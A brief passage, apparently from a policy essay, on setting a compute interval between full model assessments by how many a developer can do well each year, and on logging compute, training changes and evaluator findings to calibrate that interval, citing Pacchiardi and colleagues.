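For now, the most practical way to set the number is by how many full assessments the developer can do well in a year. If the developer records the accumulated compute at each one, along with what changed in training and what the evaluators found, it will gradually collect the measurements that Pacchiardi and colleagues would require before anyone uses compute as a proxy. If several assessments in a row found nothing new and the training recipe had stayed the same, that would be a reason to raise the budget.
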